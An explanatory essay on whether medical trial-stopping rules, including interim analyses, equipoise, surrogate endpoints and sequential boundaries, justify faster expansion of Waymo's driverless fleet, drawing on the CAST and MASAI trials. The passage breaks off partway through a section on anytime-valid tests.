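# Using medical trial-stopping rules to decide when AI deployment should speed up

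## The argument for treating a safety record like a trial stopped early

Medical researchers sometimes end a clinical trial early because the treatment works so well that they can no longer justify withholding it from the control group. In December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in a *New York Times* opinion essay that driverless cars had reached the same point. His evidence was the crash record of Waymo, the Alphabet-owned company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. If the argument holds, the officials who decide where these cars may drive should speed up their deployment, and someone could make the same argument for a medical AI or any other system with a good enough record.

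By then Waymo's cars had covered nearly 100 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the vehicle. Slotkin reported 91 percent fewer serious-injury-or-worse crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These are crashes in which police record at least one incapacitating or fatal injury. The counts behind that percentage were small, with far fewer than a hundred such crashes expected from human drivers, and they include crashes that someone else caused. In a radio interview, NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, Slotkin said that the record included two deaths and one serious injury, that the Waymo was at fault in none of them, and that the data "almost looks too good to be true". By July 2026, Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) could cite a 94 percent reduction over more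 than 220 million miles, still from the company's own figures.

The essay makes the comparison with medicine in only a few lines. Slotkin wrote that researchers halt a trial for unexpected harm, and also when a drug is doing "so well that it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". He added, "When an intervention works this clearly, you change what you do." He wanted a rapid expansion of driverless cars, which he called a public health imperative. There is a lot of harm to prevent. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the official American figures of 39,254 road deaths in 2024 and an early estimate of 36,640 for 2025.

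Slotkin limited the claim to Waymo. He wanted companies to report the miles they drive, because a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage, and he wanted independent auditors to check the data.

Other people draw the opposite lesson from medicine. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Schneier set Slotkin's passage beside an argument from a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. One of the book's two authors thinks regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as driverless cars have had, and that no drug company could excuse those deaths by pointing out that cancer patients die anyway. Schneier called both arguments compelling, though he thought Slotkin's essay read as if Waymo had paid for it. They can't both be right about what a trial would do, and judging which is closer requires knowing how trials are stopped.

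### How a trial ends early

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to groups by chance. One group gets the treatment under test, and the control group gets usual care, a placebo or nothing. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, illness and even habits that nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a large difference in results to the treatment. They judge the result by an endpoint, which is an outcome they name in advance, such as death within a year or a second stroke.

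An interim analysis is a planned look at a trial's results before the trial is due to end. The EQUATOR Network's *16b. Interim analyses and stopping criteria*, which is guidance on how to report trials, quotes a leukaemia trial that scheduled two interim analyses and a final one after 25, 47 and 84 events. The trial scheduled its analyses by events because the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the number of events, and much less on the number of patients enrolled or the time elapsed. Likewise, if serious crashes are rare, even a hundred million miles of driving may provide only modest evidence about them.

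The people running a trial normally leave reviewing the data as it comes in to a data monitoring committee. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), guidance from the American drug regulator that was still a draft in July 2026, describes this as a group with relevant expertise that regularly reviews the accumulating data and recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, appoints the committee, but the members should be independent of the sponsor. Often they are the only people who can see which group is doing better. Some sponsors use internal committees instead, which CTTI (2025), an initiative that publishes recommendations on running trials, defines separately.

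The preference for outsiders dates back to at least 1967. Advisers to the US National Heart Institute recommended formal committees that year because people closely involved in designing and running a trial may not be fully objective about its early results, according to the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006).

A committee can advise stopping a trial for benefit, harm or futility. Benefit means the treatment clearly works better than the control, and harm means it is hurting people. Futility means the trial is unlikely to produce an answer, so continuing would burden patients needlessly.

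*The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke* is the protocol of a trial on whether patients should go back on anti-clotting drugs after a brain haemorrhage. It requires its committee to have both "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that the treatment is right or wrong for some or all patients and evidence that could change how doctors treat people. As a working rule, the difference between the groups may need to reach three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a thousand at any single look at the data.

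### Equipoise

Doctors owe each patient the best care they know of, so assigning treatment at random needs a justification. The usual one is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty among experts about which option is better. While it lasts, nobody in the trial is knowingly getting worse care. Once strong interim results end that uncertainty, control patients are going without a treatment that would help them, judging by the evidence, and so are future patients. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* gives this as the main rationale for stopping early, along with getting the treatment to everyone else quickly.

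Slotkin claims that equipoise about Waymo is over. If so, a city that keeps Waymo out is like a doctor who keeps giving patients the placebo.

Even in medicine, the duty to stop a trial for benefit is less settled than the duty to stop for harm. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* accepts that researchers must stop when risks outweigh benefits. It finds the obligation much less clear when one treatment is merely doing better, because a trial usually has to run to completion before its results can change practice, and one that doesn't change practice does little for its own patients or anyone else. Stopping early also risks publicising an exaggerated benefit and missing side effects that appear late.

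Equipoise also belongs to a community of experts, so it does not end when one surgeon is persuaded. And it can disappear without good evidence, just because a treatment becomes common. *Uses of equipoise in discussions of the ethics of randomized controlled trials* found this worry in five articles about COVID-19 therapies. In one, Waterer and colleagues complained that routine use of unproven drugs was turning an experimental agent into the standard of care by default. Robotaxis could become normal in a city in the same way, regardless of their crash data.

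### Matching the parts

Slotkin's comparison needs a counterpart on the road for each part of a trial. Four of the five are easy enough to find.

| Part of a trial | With a new drug | With Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug | Waymo's driving system, in the places where it operates |
| Control group | Patients assigned by chance to a placebo or usual care | Human drivers, through a benchmark: an estimate of their crash rate on comparable roads |
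| Endpoint | An outcome named before the trial begins | In Slotkin's argument, the rate of serious-injury-or-worse crashes |
| Stopping for benefit | The trial ends and the control patients can have the drug | Officials let the fleet grow faster |
| Data monitoring committee | Independent experts who see the interim results | No equivalent; Waymo compiles the figures and outsiders study them |

The argument from *The Green Book* looks about half right. Deaths among treated patients are not enough to stop a trial. Patients die in cancer trials, so the committee checks whether more of them die with the drug than without it. A driverless fleet that kills some people, but far fewer than human drivers would have, is like a successful cancer drug.

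But sponsors sometimes stop a trial after a few deaths, without waiting to compare rates. WRKO's *Autoimmune Drug Trials Halted Following Patient Deaths* (2026) reported that Novartis had suspended eight trials of an experimental therapy after three patients died of a rare and severe immune reaction. Under the FDA draft, a single case can be enough when the event points to the drug on its own, as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, does. Other events, such as heart attacks in older patients, would often have happened anyway, so only a comparison between the groups can show whether the drug is adding to them. Most crashes also need a comparison, but when Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, the fault was clear without one. Events like that should not be ignored even if the average record is good.

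The lack of a committee is harder to dismiss. The FDA notes that US regulations require one only for emergency research done without patients' informed consent. Robotaxis also operate around pedestrians and drivers who have not consented.

### Where driving differs from a trial

Waymo chose its cities and roads, so researchers have to adjust the human benchmark for differences that randomisation would balance in a trial. Officials could in principle have run a fairer test by drawing lots for which cities got robotaxis first. Medical researchers do something similar in cluster randomised trials, which assign whole communities instead of individuals. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* describes a common way to soften these trials by giving the control communities the intervention later. Without a lottery, a large gap between Waymo and the benchmark could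 partly reflect easier driving, and the reliability of the 91 percent figure depends on how well researchers have matched the roads, the hours and the weather.

Waymo's safety record also had no planned end. A trial can stop early only if it was due to stop at a set date or size, but Waymo's record keeps growing, and anyone can declare the results overwhelming after any new release. The EQUATOR Network warns that repeated looks at accumulating data can mislead unless researchers adjust for them, and says researchers should settle the method in the trial's protocol. Slotkin had no such protocol, so he chose the moment and the standard of proof after seeing the data. That doesn't make him wrong about the size of the effect, which is very large.

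The system under study also keeps changing. A drug is normally the same molecule throughout a trial, whereas Waymo keeps rewriting its software, and it issued a recall to update it after the school-bus incidents. Slotkin counts this in the cars' favour. In the NHPR interview he pointed out that human drivers illegally pass school buses hundreds of thousands of times a year, while one update can correct the robot. That is a fair point, but it also means that the 100 million miles are an average over many versions of the driver, and the newest version has the fewest miles behind it. An update can fix an old fault and introduce a new one that none of the earlier driving would have revealed.

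The last difference helps Slotkin's argument. When a trial stops for benefit, the control patients can switch to the drug, which ends the comparison and much of the chance to learn about late side effects. Expanding a robotaxi fleet improves the comparison, because the fleet covers more miles and more kinds of road, and plenty of human drivers remain as a control group.

Michael Barnard's reply to Slotkin, CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles*, depends on this. Barnard accepts that Waymo's reductions appear real, but he treats them as an early signal and objects to any suggestion that the trial is complete. The dataset covered 96 million miles, in a country with roughly one road death per hundred million miles, so it was too small to show much about deaths. He still wants officials to allow controlled expansion into more cities, with reporting rules for every company,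 because only more driving can supply the missing evidence. Barnard and Slotkin disagree about how much is already known, but they more or less agree on what to do next and differ mostly on how fast to do it.

A trial with planned pauses is a closer model for expanding a fleet than a trial stopped early for benefit. The FDA suggests that a short trial with serious safety concerns could build in pauses so that a committee can review the results so far before the next group of patients enrols. A fleet could likewise grow in stages, with a review before each expansion.

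### Allowing, expanding and requiring

"Change what you do" does not specify who should change what. When a regulator approves a vaccine, it does not require anyone to take it or any government to pay for it. Approving driverless cars, requiring their use and funding them are likewise separate decisions.

Allowing a system to operate requires the least evidence. Officials need good reason to think that, under stated conditions, it is no more dangerous than the drivers it replaces, and they need a way to stop it. They don't need evidence of overwhelming benefit, and several American cities allowed Waymo to operate long before anyone could show it.

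Slotkin was arguing for expanding the system, and this is where the comparison with medicine fits best. If the benefit is real, each year of delay leaves people with injuries that expansion would have prevented. The evidence then has to show not only that the system was beneficial on the roads already studied, but also that the benefit will carry over to the next set.

Requiring or subsidising driverless cars is a much bigger step, because human drivers are then not the only alternative. Public money could go to buses or safer streets instead. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* grants that the early data look promising, but is sceptical of enthusiasts who extrapolate from them to tens of thousands of lives saved every year. That total assumes that driverless cars replace a large share of the country's driving and are as safe everywhere as they have been in a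 few cities.

Barnard expects cheap robotaxis to lead to more car trips and less walking, cycling and use of public transport. As a rough estimate, if serious crashes per mile fall by 91 percent and total driving grows by a factor of *m*, the number of serious crashes becomes 0.09 × *m* times what it was. Driving would have to grow about elevenfold to cancel the gain, assuming that every car did as well as Waymo's. Extra crashes are therefore a weak objection to a subsidy. Lost exercise is a stronger objection, since Barnard argues that diseases caused by inactivity shorten more lives than the collision risks of walking and cycling do, and Waymo's crash record does not measure that harm.

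## Choosing the outcome that decides

Researchers can use Waymo's crash record only to answer questions about crashes, and the answer depends on which crashes they count. Slotkin counted those with a serious injury or worse. He could have used a more common outcome, such as any injury, or waited for data on a more serious one, such as death. Counting common outcomes gives an answer sooner, but the outcomes people most want to prevent are rare.

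The early Waymo studies show how much the choice of outcome matters. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, October 2023) covered 7.14 million rider-only miles and reported 0.41 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. That is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 20, already a striking difference. But at the benchmark rate Waymo now uses, 0.21 per million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two crashes causing serious injury or worse over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a better than one in five chance of having no such crashes.

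*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) needed about eight times as many miles to draw statistical conclusions about more serious crashes. In June 2026, at 271 million miles, Waymo still did not report deaths separately because it had too few miles for a statistically significant result.

### The ladder of crash outcomes

The table lists outcomes from least to most serious. The last column gives the distance over which human drivers would have 25 such events, the number that triggered the first interim analysis in the leukaemia trial described earlier. The injury and airbag rates are Waymo's benchmarks for the cities where it operates. The death rate is a national one from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so the bottom row is only a rough guide.

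| Outcome | What counts | Human rate per million miles | Miles for 25 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violation | Breaking a traffic law, whether or not anyone is hurt | No reliable figure | Unknown |
| Minor contact | Any touch that causes damage, however slight | No reliable figure | Unknown |
| Any injury | Anyone reported hurt, inside or outside the car | 3.77 | 7 million |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag fires in any vehicle involved | 1.61 | 16 million |
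| Serious injury or worse | Police record an incapacitating or fatal injury | 0.21 | 120 million |
| Death | Someone dies | 0.011 to 0.014 | About 2 billion |

Rule violations are useful warnings because they can expose a specific fault before it hurts anyone, as the school-bus incidents did. But they are a poor basis for comparison with human drivers, because police see only a small part of the violations that humans commit, and some violations have little to do with injuries.

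Minor contacts have a similar problem. Federal rules make driverless companies report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers often just drive away. Waymo cites estimates that at least 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reports, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour, and Waymo knows of no reliable comparable figure for human drivers. Most crashes in the federal data are minor. In a sample of 1,477 automated-driving crashes, *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) counted 1,336 with no injury, 109 with a minor injury and 32 with anything worse.

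Even an outcome that sounds objective can mean different things for automated and human-driven cars. Towing, for example, is a common sign that a crash was severe. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of 2,450 crashes involving automated driving systems, Jang (2026) found 791 in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage can't explain the difference, because the automated car was disproportionately the stationary one that someone else hit. Companies tow an automated car whenever it can't resume driving itself, damaged or not, so a count of tows partly measures how they run their fleets.

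Counting any injury gets closer to what matters, but it puts a bruise and a broken spine in the same category. The injury rate for human drivers also depends on a correction for unreported crashes, which may not be right for every city. Injury counts also depend on whether anyone is in the car, and Jang found that about half of driverless crashes happened with nobody on board. In one comparison, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the 167 driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with people in them, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap.

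Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on whether the question is about public health or driving ability. Fewer people are hurt when a car is empty, which is a real gain for public health. But that gain comes from the empty seats and not from better driving, so it would shrink if the cars carried passengers more of the time.

An airbag fires whether or not anyone is on board, so airbag counts are a good check on this. Waymo points out that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries. This doesn't contradict Jang, who studied the share of crashes that injure someone, whereas Waymo's figures also reflect how rarely its cars crash. But airbag counts are a poor measure of the danger to people outside cars. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers covering the same mileage would have about 200 crashes that injure pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists,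 roughly a fifth of all their injury crashes. Waymo's breakdown of airbag crashes has no row for any of these groups, and its catch-all row has only nine expected crashes.

Counting only crashes that cause serious injury or worse brings those people back in and leaves out bruises. The weakness of this outcome is its small numbers, since Waymo's whole record contains about three such crashes. A police officer has to judge the severity, and Waymo has to request each police report. If Waymo can't get a report before publication, it marks the case as unknown, and with so few crashes, two or three unknown cases could matter a lot.

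Deaths leave the least room for argument about what to count, but they will be too few to decide much for a long time.

### How substitutes mislead

Using injury crashes to judge whether a fleet will kill fewer people means relying on a surrogate endpoint, an outcome measured in place of the one that matters because it comes sooner or more often. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as an example that works. Lowering it does a patient no immediate good, but trials have amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood-pressure drug only has to lower blood pressure. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, but according to *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions*, a treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture its effect on the final outcome.

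The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case where that condition failed. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats starting in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent deaths, but a pilot study of 500 patients had been too small to tell. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the full trial began at 27 centres in June 1987, with a planned 4,400 patients and sudden cardiac death as its main outcome.

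The investigators first gave each patient a drug openly and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. If it did, they randomly assigned the patient to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. By 30 March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and randomised 1,727 of them. So treatment had already succeeded, judged by the surrogate, in every patient they compared.

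After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the risk of death at 2.5 times the placebo group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5 (roughly the range of values compatible with the data). The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. NEJM Clinician (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped it for excess deaths too.

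Other treatments show the same pattern as CAST. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a sepsis drug that relieved shock but increased deaths, and *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* cites fluoride, which made bones denser while fractures went up.

Crashes are a better surrogate than extra heartbeats, because the route from a crash to an injury is short and well understood. A fleet that had fewer crashes of every kind would almost certainly kill fewer people. The risk is that the mix of crashes changes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 18 injury crashes for each serious-injury-or-worse crash, but a driverless fleet may not keep that ratio. Jang found that the mix does differ. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human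 drivers, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. These differences may well favour the driverless cars, but nobody can work out how many people a driverless fleet will kill by applying the human ratio to its injury crashes.

### Why "or worse" includes deaths

"Serious injury or worse" is a composite endpoint, which counts an event if any one of several outcomes occurs. Researchers often combine outcomes to get more events from the same number of patients or miles. Waymo also includes deaths because, if it counted serious injuries alone, a system whose crashes killed people instead of injuring them would look much safer than it was.

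Something like this happened in CAST. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), found no difference between the groups in non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks. If the investigators had counted only those events, both drugs would have seemed harmless.

Including deaths doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that over 100 million miles human drivers have 20 crashes with serious injuries and one fatal crash, while a driverless fleet has five of each. The fleet has 75 percent fewer serious-injury crashes. When fatal crashes are included, it has 10 crashes instead of 21, or 52 percent fewer. But it has five times as many fatal crashes, and the combined total obscures this because most of the crashes it includes are not fatal.

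Even in a well-run trial, a drug can succeed on the chosen endpoint while more of the patients taking it die. Researchers gave metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, to patients having surgery other than heart surgery. The trial's composite endpoint combined cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal cardiac arrests. It occurred in 5.8 percent of the metoprolol group and 6.9 percent of the placebo group, so the drug worked by that measure. But according to NEJM Clinician, 3.1 percent of the metoprolol group died of any cause and 1.0 percent had strokes, compared with 2.3 and 0.5 percent of the placebo group. Most of the events in the composite were heart attacks, which the drug reduced, and non-fatal strokes weren't included.

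A fleet's deaths therefore need their own line in the results, even while there are too few of them to prove a benefit.

### An early answer in breast screening

Stopping a trial for benefit ends the comparison for every outcome, not just the deciding one. By then, the trial may have recorded few events for outcomes that are rarer or slower to appear, so the evidence on harms is often limited.

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows how much can be missing at an interim analysis. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

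The deciding outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening missed them. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, they tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening. But counting them required following every woman for at least two years.

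To check safety earlier, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues planned an analysis after 80,000 women had enrolled, described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. It used an outcome available sooner, the number of cancers found at screening. The existing programme found about five per 1,000 women, and the investigators could halt the trial if the AI group's rate was three or lower. The table shows that analysis and the two that followed, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

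| Analysis | Women randomised | Outcome, per 1,000 women | AI group | Standard reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safety analysis, 2022 | 80,033 | Cancers found at screening | 6.1 (5.4–6.9) | 5.1 (4.4–5.8) | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |
| All women, published 2025 | 105,934 | Cancers found at screening | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Deciding outcome, published 2026 | 105,934 | Interval cancers | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

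At the interim stage, screening had found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard-reading group, with 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists in the AI group. The investigators were right to let the trial continue. Lång and colleagues also concluded that the method was safe and that clinics short of radiologists could consider using it. Meeting the minimum detection rate would not have been enough to support that conclusion, because a rate of four per 1,000 would have met it comfortably while missing a fifth of the cancers that standard reading finds. The direct comparison between the groups is more reassuring. The confidence interval for the ratio of their detection rates starts at about 1.0, which makes a large drop in detection unlikely. This result could reasonably have supported a closely monitored pilot elsewhere.

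The difference in detection could not have supported ending the trial and announcing a benefit. It narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and no woman had yet completed two years of follow-up. It also wasn't clear that finding more cancers was good. Of the 41 extra cancers in the AI group, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of these would never harm the patient, so finding them can lead to needless treatment. Lång and colleagues knew that tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers.

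The later results were mostly good. With all the women included, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, found a clear increase in detection. The AI group still had more in situ cancers, 68 against 45, but no increase in the lowest-grade ones, which eased the worry about needless treatment. The interim analysis had not graded the in situ cancers, so it couldn't have shown this.

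*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the result on interval cancers more than three years after the interim analysis. The investigators had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18 percent increase, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The AI group had fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily have been chance.

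Stopping enrolment at the interim analysis might have kept the trial from reaching this result. With only the first 80,000 women and the same rates, the interval would have extended to an increase of about 24 percent, and the investigators could not have ruled out the harm that worried them most. Even the full trial leaves important questions open. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint.

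### Committing to the outcome in advance

Detection was MASAI's fast outcome. Poor detection could have halted the trial, but good detection could not end it early as a success. The same rule would suit driverless cars. A rise in minor crashes or violations could slow a fleet's expansion at once, but a fall would not be enough to speed it up.

1. **Name one deciding outcome.** For cars the best candidate is serious-injury-or-worse crashes per mile, counting anyone hurt in the crash, whoever was at fault. It is close to what people care about, and a large fleet can produce enough evidence on it within a few years. A small company with ten million miles can't, since human drivers would have only about two such crashes over that distance. It may have good evidence on injuries of any kind, but it should not present that as evidence on serious ones.

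2. **List the harms that can veto expansion, however good the deciding outcome looks.** Deaths belong on the list, as do injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, and so do violations that reveal a specific fault. In breast screening the list might include false alarms and low-grade in situ cancers. Each item needs a level that triggers the veto, because otherwise supporters can dismiss any bad result and opponents can seize on any single crash.

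3. **Fix both before looking at the data, along with the definitions.** The official has to settle how to treat empty cars, for instance, and what happens when a police report is missing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a checklist for crash studies, called RAVE, which adds that the crashes and the miles must cover the same kinds of road and operating conditions. Waymo already does some of this. It says that it publishes its benchmarks and methods first, and evaluates an outcome only when earlier calculations indicate that there are enough miles to detect a difference. But it reports several outcomes without saying which one should decide, and the company whose expansion is at stake chooses them. The regulator should choose the deciding outcome and the vetoes, and publish them before the company releases its next set of figures.

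## Setting the evidence threshold before looking at the data

A regulator who has named the deciding outcome still has to decide, before the next figures come out, how strong the evidence must be. Most of the methods trial statisticians use to set that threshold assume a trial with a planned end, which a driverless fleet doesn't have.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose researchers compare a drug that does nothing with a placebo. They divide the difference between the groups by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance, to get a number called *z*. By convention, they call the difference statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If they check the data only once, at the end of the trial, they have a 5 percent risk of a false positive.

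If researchers look at the data five times at equal intervals, and stop the first time *z* passes 1.96 in either direction, a useless drug has about a 14 percent chance of producing a false positive. The risk would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, if the looks were independent, but each look includes all the earlier data. Half of the 14 percent are false benefits, so the drug has about a 7 percent chance of passing as a success, instead of the intended 2.5 percent.

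With ten looks at the data, the total risk of a false positive is about 19 percent, and with twenty it is about 25 percent. The risk approaches 100 percent as the number of looks grows, so researchers who could keep enrolling patients and checking the results forever would eventually find a "significant" effect for any useless drug.

If a robotaxi company published new figures every three months, its supporters would have twenty chances in five years to find a favorable result. They would have even more if they could also choose among several outcomes and cities.

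### Three boundaries for five looks

A stopping boundary stricter than 1.96 at some or all of the looks brings the risk over the whole trial back down to 5 percent. The table gives the *z* required under three common methods.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 5 (planned end) | 2.41 | 2.04 | About 2 |

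Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. To find it, a statistician calculates the chance that a useless drug would pass a given value of *z* on at least one of the five looks, and raises that value until the chance is 5 percent.

O'Brien and Fleming's method sets a high threshold at the first look and lowers it at each later one. With five looks, the threshold at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*). At the first look that is 4.56, which chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials. At the last look it is 2.04, barely stricter than the usual 1.96, because the early thresholds are so high that they use up very little of the permitted error.

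Haybittle and Peto's method is the easiest to remember. Researchers stop early only if the effect is about three standard errors from zero, and they apply nearly the ordinary test at the end. Using exactly 1.96 standard errors as the final threshold would put the total risk of a false positive slightly above 5 percent, and using 1.99 would correct that. The committee for RESTART, the stroke trial described earlier, had a similar working rule.

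The choice of method can change whether a trial stops early and whether the drug succeeds. If *z* is 2.5 at the second look, the trial can stop under Pocock's boundary but has to continue under O'Brien-Fleming or Haybittle-Peto. If *z* is 2.2 at the planned end, the drug succeeds under O'Brien-Fleming and Haybittle-Peto but fails under Pocock.

Most trialists prefer strict early boundaries, partly because few researchers want to explain that their drug failed a test it would have passed if nobody had looked early. Pocock's method also requires a larger trial. To keep a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, researchers must raise the maximum number of patients by about 20 percent, compared with about 3 percent for O'Brien-Fleming.

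The more important reason is that early data are limited in ways that *z* does not measure. Patients have had little time to develop late side effects, and the first ones to enrol may not be typical. Slides from the University of Washington describe a trial of fluorouracil and levamisole, two drugs given after surgery for colon cancer. By spring 1988 the data showed strong trends in how often the cancer returned, but the median follow-up for survival was less than 18 months. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe these drugs would also want to know about survival.

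The ethical argument for Pocock's method is that his boundary tends to end a trial sooner when a treatment works well but not spectacularly, so fewer patients go without it. The argument is stronger for driverless cars than for drugs, because expanding a fleet doesn't end the comparison with human drivers. A regulator could reasonably accept a less strict early boundary for a small expansion than a committee would for ending a trial. Rare harms would still be just as hard to see in the early data.

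### Looking at unplanned times

All three methods, as described above, assume a fixed number of looks at the data, spaced at equal intervals. In practice, the timing depends on when committee members can meet and how quickly events occur. Lan and DeMets solved this by deciding in advance how fast the committee may use up the permitted error.

Let *t* be the fraction of the planned information that the trial has collected, usually the events so far divided by the planned total. A spending function gives the share of the error budget that the committee may have used by that point. It starts at zero and reaches the full budget when *t* = 1. For a budget of 2.5 percent on the benefit side, the version that imitates O'Brien-Fleming is:

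α(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√*t*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The other 2.5 percentage points of the usual 5 percent cover false findings of harm.

The colon cancer trial planned to follow patients until 500 had died and to analyze the data after every 125 deaths. The table lists the thresholds in the University of Washington's slides alongside the error that the formula allows. A p-value here is the probability of seeing a benefit at least as large as the one observed if the drugs did nothing.

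| Deaths | *t* | Error spent so far | p-value needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.25 | 0.0007% | 0.00001 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.15% | 0.0015 |
| 375 | 0.75 | 0.97% | 0.009 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 0.022 |

In a comparison of two equal groups, the trial could stop at 125 deaths only if the drugs had cut the death rate by more than half. At 500 deaths, a cut of about a sixth would be enough.

Suppose the committee can't meet at 375 deaths and meets at 300 instead. Then *t* is 0.6, and the formula allows 0.38 percent in total. The committee has already used 0.15 percent, so it can use 0.23 percent on this look, which a statistician converts into a threshold. The committee doesn't have to know the dates in advance. But it shouldn't add a look in response to a result that came close to the boundary, because the method assumes that the timing doesn't depend on the results.

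The planned total is a problem for a growing fleet because the evidence threshold depends on it. Suppose the fleet has had 50 crashes of the kind used to make the decision. If the plan was to evaluate it after 100, then *t* is 0.5, and a first look at that point would need a p-value of at most 0.0015. If the plan was to evaluate it after 50, then *t* is 1 and a p-value of at most 0.025 would be enough, even though the crashes and miles are the same. Without a plan, supporters and opponents can each choose a total that gives the result they want.

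A regulator could choose an arbitrary total for the amount of data, and that would work for a single decision. But the fleet would keep driving after the permitted error was used up. If the evidence fell just short, the regulator could not add another year of data and test again without exceeding the permitted error, so it would have to begin a new evaluation.

### A test that allows constant checking

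Other tests stay valid no matter how often anyone checks the data, and they don't need a planned end. Statisticians call them always-valid or anytime-valid tests. The version for counts of events is short enough to work out on a calculator:

E = rⁿ × exp((1 − r)μ)

Here *n* is the number of events the fleet has had, and μ is the number expected over the same miles at the benchmark rate. The regulator chooses *r*, the rate ratio being tested, in advance. For example, *r* = 0.5 represents a fleet with half the human crash rate.

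If crashes happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of exactly *n* crashes is then proportional to (rμ)ⁿ × exp(−rμ) for a fleet with *r* times the human rate, and to μⁿ × exp(−μ) for a fleet with the human rate. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the formula for E. An E of 10 means the record is ten times as probable if the fleet has *r* times the human rate as if it matches human drivers.

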